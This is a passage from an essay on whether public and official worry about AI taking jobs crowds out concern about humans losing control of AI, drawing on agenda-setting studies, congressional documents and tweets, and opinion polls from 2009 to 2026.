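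News about the environment suggests that related subjects compete less than unrelated ones. On Sweden's main public news programme between 1961 and 2010, heavy coverage of one environmental problem went with more coverage of others, but economic crises and wars reduced environmental coverage. If AI follows the same pattern, coverage of jobs and coverage of control should tend to rise together, and a recession or a war would reduce both. The comparison is loose, because one reporter may cover every environmental story, while a newspaper may assign stories about AI and jobs to its economics staff and stories about control of AI to its science staff.

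A new concern can also come to dominate a broader issue once people see it as an instance of that issue. *Ascendant Public Opinion* (Egan, Konisky and Mullin, 2022) calls this pattern "ascendant public opinion" and describes how, over three decades, climate change has increasingly shaped the way Americans think about the environment in general.

Something similar could have happened with jobs and AI. At a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's old warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman may have had in mind the effect on jobs, which the senator called "my biggest nightmare". Altman answered about jobs, and another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear. This is only one exchange, from six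 years after the jobs debate ended, but it shows how an official can take a warning about control of AI as a warning about jobs.

Organisations with fixed budgets would be better evidence of trade-offs than opinion polls. When climate change gained attention, critics accused American environmental groups of abandoning older causes such as biodiversity. *Paving the way or crowding out?* (Boscarino, 2015) examined this accusation using the groups' websites and financial statements. Similar records would show whether think tanks and foundations that took up automation after 2013 gave up other work on AI to do so.

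### What American officials paid attention to

The closest evidence so far comes from official documents. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), the political scientist Daniel Schiff studied 63 documents on AI, about 2,300 pages in all, that the US government had published or endorsed between 2016 and 2020. He labelled paragraphs by the problem or solution they discussed. Workforce and education came up as a problem in 49 of the documents, while the warnings of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared.

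The workforce problem in these documents was largely a shortage of people with the skills to build and use AI. Very few documents called for a stronger safety net or redistributive taxes, the remedies that writers worried about automation had asked for. The most common problem was the risk of missing out on AI's benefits. The documents discussed jobs and omitted control, but if anything crowded out concerns about control, it was more likely the promise of growth than fear of unemployment.

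Officials also had little need to choose among themes. In 36 of the 63 documents, they discussed AI as a source of innovation, a contest with other countries and an ethical problem, although innovation was the most frequent theme in 40 of the 63. One person labelled all the documents, most of which came from the executive branch. Mentioning a subject in a report also takes little effort, so the documents are a poor guide to how officials spent their time.

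In a second study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Schiff asked whether members of Congress paid more attention to AI when the public did. He compared 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI to 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019. In a week when public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI than their usual 6.7, a rise of 22 percent. The increase was nearly as large for public tweets about innovation, but for tweets about ethics it was smaller and could have been due to chance.

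Ethics grew from almost nothing to about half of Congress members' tweets about AI in three years, while innovation held steady, so ethics did not displace innovation. Schiff's ethics category covers topics from racial bias to safety, and he did not track lost jobs or loss of control separately. People who use #AI are also not representative of the public, and many probably work in the industry.

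Control concerns had no figure like the 47 percent. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports an experiment in which Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested how much such information matters. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and others only described the think tank. According to LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the stories worked as well as the expert information. The lack of a famous number therefore need not have kept control concerns from getting attention. They had plenty of stories, though the best-known ones came from films, which may have made officials take them less seriously.

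### What happened when concern about control rose

The timing of the two concerns is another test. If worry about jobs holds back concern about control of AI, concern about control should grow when worry about jobs fades. Worry about jobs should rise first if it makes people more open to concern about control. If both respond to visible progress in AI, they should rise at about the same time.

| Period | Likely triggers for concern about control | Worry about jobs in the same period |
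|---|---|---|
| From late 2009 | Progress in neural networks, a front-page story on a meeting of AI researchers | Rising in the following years |
| 2014 to 2015 | Bostrom's book, warnings from Musk and Hawking, the open letter on safety | Rising, at the height of the jobs debate |
| 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4, the pause letter, the statement on extinction | Rising |
| September 2026 | A resignation from Anthropic and a colleague's estimate of the risk | High, direction unclear |

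The first rise in AI coverage began about two years before *Race Against the Machine* appeared. Fast and Horvitz don't claim to know the cause, but they note that the rise followed advances in neural networks and a front-page story about the AAAI panel on AI's long-term future. Horvitz had co-chaired the panel, so he was not a neutral judge of its importance. Still, a 2009 New York Times article they quote already described scientists debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control.

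A philosopher's book and warnings from famous people outside economics triggered the concern about control of AI in 2014 and 2015. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 article that explains the fears of "Mr. Musk and Mr. Hawking". The jobs debate was at its height in the same two years, and Ford's *Rise of the Robots* came out in 2015. Concern about control still drew attention, which is not what crowding out would predict, though nobody knows how much more it would have drawn without the competition.

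The 2023 rise in attention followed ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the statement on extinction all followed within three months. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study of newspaper headlines by Sanguinetti and Palomo, in which AI coverage increased and became more negative after ChatGPT's launch.

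Worry about jobs rose in the same period. In 2023, Gallup found that 22 percent of American workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up from 15 percent in 2021. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT caused the surge of interest and investment in AI, which led to more concern about existential risk. ChatGPT could also explain the increased worry about jobs, since people who had watched a chatbot write a letter could become worried about both.

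Fear of AI then became less prominent in Washington. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) contrasts the "far more fear-based" debate of May 2023 with the debate two years later, when Congress paid somewhat more attention to AI's benefits and argued over whether states should regulate it. The institute is a think tank that favours limited government, so it had a reason to present the fear as temporary. But its account agrees with Schiff's reading that the earlier documents gave the most space to AI's benefits.

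On 8 September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Within days Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten. In a Politico poll taken soon afterward and reported by Anadolu Ajansı's *Anket*, 17 percent of Americans called the risk of AI destroying humanity almost certain, 20 percent called it seriously high and a third called it moderate. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival.

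That 73 percent can't be compared directly with an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, which asked how likely AI was to destroy humanity rather than how concerned people were. People can be very concerned about something they think unlikely. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 53 percent of the 1,770 Americans YouGov polled answered somewhat or very likely. The older poll is more useful as a baseline, because it found that 63 percent already thought it likely that people would lose control of AI, eleven months before Coxon resigned. The news of September 2026 may have made an existing fear more visible more than it created one.

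To show a trend, a survey must ask the same question in the same way at two dates. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026. Concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals and was nearly unchanged among conservatives, at 45 and then 44 percent. More capable AI reached both groups, so that alone can't explain the gap. Party politics probably contributed, since by 2026 a Republican president was promoting the industry. The comparison covers three years, so it can't isolate the effect of one resignation.

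Worry about jobs had not faded by then. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published in the same month, found that Americans were concerned AI might take jobs and wanted its development slowed but not stopped. Without the same question from earlier years, the poll can't show whether worry about jobs was rising or merely high. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about losing control of AI.

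People who report high concern in a poll may not act on it. In the 2025 survey, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* argues that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public pressure, and that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearer harms such as lost jobs. The centre wrote the paper as advice for campaigners. Concern about AI in general can also rise without more concern about control, because a person who joins a campaign to save jobs may never ask whether anyone can switch the machines off.
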